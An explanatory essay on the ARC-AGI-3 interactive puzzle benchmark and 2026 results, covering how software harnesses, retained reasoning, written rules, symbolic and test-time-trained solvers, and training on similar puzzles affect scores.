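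In ARC-AGI-3, the player gets a screen of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours and a list of possible actions, but no explanation of the objects or the goal. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* discusses one game, cd82, in which one action turns a bucket and another dips it in paint. The player has to reproduce a pattern from the top left of the screen. To win, the player must realise that the bucket's direction determines which side the paint covers, and turn it before dipping it.

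Extra actions lower the score, so it measures how much experience a player needs as well as whether the player can finish. The Foundation had about 500 members of the public play the games, and its baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed that level. A score of 100% means completing every level in no more actions than the baseline. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

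Anyone can play 25 of the 135 games online, so their solutions may end up in training data. The Foundation therefore bases its official scores on unpublished games. It argues in ARC Prize (2026) that a model can't memorise hidden games and has to learn them on the spot. Testing a commercial model means sending the puzzles to its maker's computers, so the Foundation uses a semi-private set for these tests. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* (2026), the contest's public standings also use a semi-private set, while a fully private set decides the winners.

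### From under 1% to 100%

A model needs software to play these games. The software passes it the screen, carries out the action it chooses and determines how much of its own past it can see. Engineers call this software a harness. The Foundation's Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. Its Provider Adapter harness uses features from the model's developer that preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and summarise long conversations. These are the official scores on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026:

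| Month | Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 0.18% | – |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 0.43% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon (Google DeepMind) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 81.2% | – |

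To find out why the spring models did so badly, ARC Prize compared 160 replays and reasoning records with a correct strategy for each game. The most common problem was that a model identified what an action did but never turned this into a rule it could plan with. In cd82, Opus 4.7 had identified by its sixth step that one action turned the bucket and another dipped it, but it never combined the two.

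The models also mistook unfamiliar games for ones they resembled, such as Tetris, Frogger or Sokoban, and wasted actions on moves that would make sense in those games. GPT-5.5 treated a game about key combinations as Breakout. Associative structure without relational structure could produce this mistake, because the model would link a new game to an old one that looks similar and apply the old rules without checking whether the parts of the two games correspond, as Gentner's account of analogy requires.

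ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports very different results. With the Provider Adapter and its longest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected models to need many more actions than people even when they solved a game, since a model could try things until something worked. Instead, it found that leading models usually play about as efficiently as people once they have understood a game. This is evidence against the idea that Astra won by brute force.

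*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a press report, gives the December results, including those of the competition, whose winning programs can run offline. Tufa Labs won on ARC-AGI-3 with 72.56%. On ARC-AGI-2, the entrant Fields Model scored 91.25% on the private set, where the best score a year earlier was about 24%. Four teams passed 85%.

### What the model can remember

The same model can score 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness. OpenAI had already looked into this in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% although it had solved a longstanding open problem in graph theory. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some short notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn.

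The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. A screen has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the record could hold at most 42 screens. A game can last far longer than that, and some of GPT-6 Astra's notes on one game date from frame 708.

OpenAI changed both settings, keeping the reasoning and replacing deletion with compaction, in which the system summarises a long conversation and continues from the summary. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced a sixth as much output. Neither change altered the weights or gave the model information about the games, so the gain came from letting it build on what it had already worked out.

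GPT-6 Astra's results fit this explanation. The Foundation tested six settings for how much the model reasons before it acts. Scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the Standard harness, but only from 96.7% to 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. A model needs little reasoning per turn if its understanding persists, but much more if it has to rebuild that understanding every turn. On the games that both setups solved, the Provider Adapter runs also used 49% fewer tokens, the small units in which models process text.

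The spring results therefore reflect memory as well as the ability to find rules. The replays show that the models scoring under 1% had wrong theories, but a harness that discards reasoning would make those theories harder to correct. Memory was not GPT-5.6 Sol's only problem, because its score of 38.3% is still below OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester.

### Rules written during play

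A model's weights normally stay fixed while it plays a game, so whatever it learns about that game must be in its reasoning, notes or files. This structure is built at run time, and some of it can be inspected.

Astra wrote its notes in a shorthand it invented. In a game with mechanisms of adjustable length, it wrote the plan "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are the colours of two mechanisms. Another entry, "9−=(39,4)", recorded the screen position of the control for an operation. In a different game, "P=(24,20), empty, facing west" meant that the player was at (24,20), carrying nothing and facing west.

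These notes bind the length 3 to mechanism 8 and the length 2 to mechanism 10, and a plan with the lengths swapped would be a different string. A model that writes its bindings down one at a time doesn't need to hold them all in a single vector.

The Foundation also tested Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run programs. In a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program for finding routes, then added programs for combat and moving patrols. It used another program to compare its predictions with what happened. The result is an explicit world model. Richens and colleagues proved that one can reconstruct a world model from a competent agent's choices, but here one can read much of the model directly in the files.

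Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, made this procedure compulsory. Their harness, Schema, has the model do two jobs:

1. Decide which parts of the screen are objects, and which variables and relations describe the state of the game.
2. Write a program for how each action changes that state, test the program against the record of play so far, revise it where it fails, and plan inside it.

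The harness leaves the weights alone, and the scores of GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games show how much it adds:

| Harness | Score |
|---|---|
| Official | 13.3% |
| Official, with retained reasoning and compaction | 38.3% |
| Schema | 95.35% |

The last figure includes second attempts, because Zeng and colleagues reran any game that scored below 80 with longer reasoning and kept the better result. The reruns are unlikely to explain a jump of 57 points, but the table compares complete systems, so the separate effects of objects, programs and testing remain unknown.

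The leading competition entries work in a similar way on much weaker hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that uses an open model without internet access. For grid puzzles, several agents independently write and test programs that transform the input, and another agent inspects and revises their answers. For the games, each agent tests its hypotheses in short bursts of actions. It saves confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts to files, so that it can still use them when the conversation grows too long. The system scored 87.22 on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56 on the one for ARC-AGI-3. Frieder trained no weights on the test games, and credits the scores to many design and training choices rather than any single component.

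Testing is probably the important step, and Lake and Baroni's meta-trained network lacked it. An agent that has written a rule as a program can run it on the examples and notice an error. ARC Prize (2025) had already identified such cycles of proposing and revising, which it called refinement loops, as the main development of the previous year. The program also treats every value of a variable alike, as does the rule for "P and Q" on Fodor and Pylyshyn's tape.

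However, code is not essential. With retained reasoning, Astra scored 99.9% on the official harness, which OpenAI describes as having no tools. This result is harder to interpret than the shorthand, because the Foundation's examples of shorthand come from notes that Astra selected to carry forward, while the developer's software in the Provider Adapter runs preserves reasoning that the Foundation cannot see. That reasoning may consist of similar rules, but outsiders know least about the structure behind the highest scores.

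### Solvers without a large language model

All of these systems rely on a language model to propose the rules, and that model may have learned a great deal about objects and relations from its training text. AlexNot has no neural network, so it shows how well explicit rules work without that help. Case and Danger (*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*) built it to search for the program that best compresses a puzzle's examples.

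Suppose a puzzle has three example outputs of 10 × 10 cells. A program that stored all 300 colours would fit the examples perfectly, but it would be long and useless for a new input. The rule "Give the largest shape the colour of the corner cell" would fit just as well and take only a handful of operations. AlexNot weighs errors against length, so it selects the short rule. It finds candidates by evolutionary search, repeatedly altering programs and keeping the better ones, with pattern-matchers for basic notions guiding the search. Its bias towards short programs and its pattern-matchers are built-in structure, while the program it finds for a puzzle is run-time structure.

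AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 set in about 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle, at a cost of $0.000035. Case and Danger combined it with NVARC, the neural system that won the 2025 competition, and the combination scored 31.53% in the contest's standings. They take this as evidence that neural and symbolic methods work better together. The gain over NVARC alone may be small, because *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) reports 27.64% for NVARC in 2025 and 29.72% for the version released later. Case and Danger do not recommend a return to purely symbolic AI.

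For comparison, Faisal mentions a small neural network with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the public standings, slightly more than AlexNot and NVARC together. This score is not comparable with AlexNot's own 13.33%, because the standings use hidden puzzles and the 13.33% comes from the public set. On the public set, *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* gives 7.8% for TRM, a network of 7 million parameters.

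Many of these solvers keep training after they receive the test puzzles. In the leave-one-out version of this method, the solver hides one of a puzzle's examples and trains the network to produce it from the rest. Three examples give three exercises, and rotating and reflecting the grids in all eight possible ways raises that to 24. The ARChitects team also used these rotated and reflected versions to choose among answers, preferring those to which the network assigned high probability in several versions. This applies the same idea as sharing weights across a symmetry, but while solving the puzzle instead of in the network's design.

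*44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* (Vakde) trains a small transformer from random weights for an hour and a half on the examples from all the puzzles, including the test puzzles with their answers hidden. Each puzzle gets one learned vector, which the network adds to its input. Since all puzzles share the same weights, this vector has to encode whatever is specific to that puzzle's rule. The network scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1 but only 7% on ARC-AGI-2.

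Training at test time blurs the line between structure learned in advance and structure built while solving a puzzle. Like notes, what the solver learns is specific to one puzzle and appears only while it works on that puzzle, but it is stored in the weights, where nobody can read it as a rule. A solver can therefore succeed with this method without a person or a machine writing out the rule. So far these small solvers are well behind the leading systems, so they show only that modest scores don't require explicit rules.

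### Practice on similar puzzles

A hidden test set prevents a system from memorising the answers, but the system may still have been trained on puzzles much like the hidden ones. Developers openly train systems this way for the grid puzzles. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* describes a program that generates unlimited new puzzles that follow the rules of the ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles, and a project in which a language model wrote new puzzle generators by adapting existing ones. That project used the resulting puzzles to train one model that writes programs and another that outputs the answer grid directly.

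Vakde also says that every concept in the ARC evaluation puzzles occurs in the training puzzles. If so, a system that has practised enough faces new combinations of familiar concepts. This is still a hard case of compositional generalisation, but it is easier than finding an unfamiliar kind of rule. As with Lake and Baroni's miniature languages, the designers have built some of their knowledge of the test into the training data.

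General language models may have had practice on ARC puzzles without anyone arranging it. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in 2025 that models used the benchmark's numbering of colours in their reasoning although nobody had told them about it. This suggests that their training data included ARC puzzles, but not that it included the hidden test puzzles. After several years of public discussion, it would be hard to keep ARC puzzles out of the training data.

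This objection applies less to ARC-AGI-3 because the benchmark is new and systems have to explore its games. It still applies, since developers can learn from the 25 public games what the hidden ones are like, and could generate thousands of similar games. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones under the official harness. Familiarity could cause that gap, but so could a difference in difficulty.

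A broader worry is that models reason well only where training has supplied the relevant knowledge. The Foundation tried to avoid this in its games by leaving out cultural knowledge and relying on basic notions that people share. In July, a model that could do research mathematics but not simple puzzle games looked like a clear case of ability limited by training knowledge. Much of that weakness turned out to come from the harness, and little of it remained on these games in the September and December scores. The Foundation does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, and it notes that ARC-AGI-3 has a narrow format with deterministic rules and closed-ended goals.

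### Winning with the wrong rule

A solver can also reach the correct answer using a different rule from the one the puzzle's author intended. In the invented grid puzzle, the largest shape might be the leftmost one in every example. A solver with the rule "recolour the leftmost shape" would then answer correctly whenever the largest shape in the test grid was on the far left too.

In replays of the game ka59, Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 actions while acting on the false theory that a click teleported the active character. The mistake did not prevent it from finishing that level, but the second level required the player to match shapes and push them. Opus 4.7 kept to its theory, now in the form that clicking a target would fill it, and never recovered. Its success on the first level therefore did not show that it understood the game.

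The Foundation found this by writing down the correct strategy for each game, having AI coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and checking the findings by hand. The method tests for the intended rule directly, but it depends on the model's stated reasoning, which may not match what determined its actions. GPT-5.5 did not return its reasoning in the normal test, so the Foundation used a different setup to elicit explanations, which means that the model's official score and its explanations come from different runs.

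In the games, a rule that fitted earlier levels by accident often fails on later ones. A system that completes every level of every game in fewer actions than most people therefore probably has rules close to the right ones. Grid puzzles are a weaker check because they usually require only one or two answers, which a shortcut can produce.

A system may have exactly the right rules without having them in its weights. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13%, 38% and 95% on the same games with the same weights, so the scores must also depend on something besides the weights. Conversely, AlexNot and a neural network can solve the same grid puzzle even though their internal workings have nothing in common.

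Comparing models in the same harness gives better evidence about the models themselves. Under the Standard harness, scores rose from 0.43% for GPT-5.5 to 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in about seven months, and differences between the models must account for most of that rise. But the improvement could come from representing relations more cleanly, guessing better rules from similar games, choosing more useful notes, or making fewer mistakes in long calculations. The weights might contain mechanisms like the symbolic induction heads in Llama3-70B, but outside researchers can't look for them in the top-scoring closed models because they don't have access to the activations.
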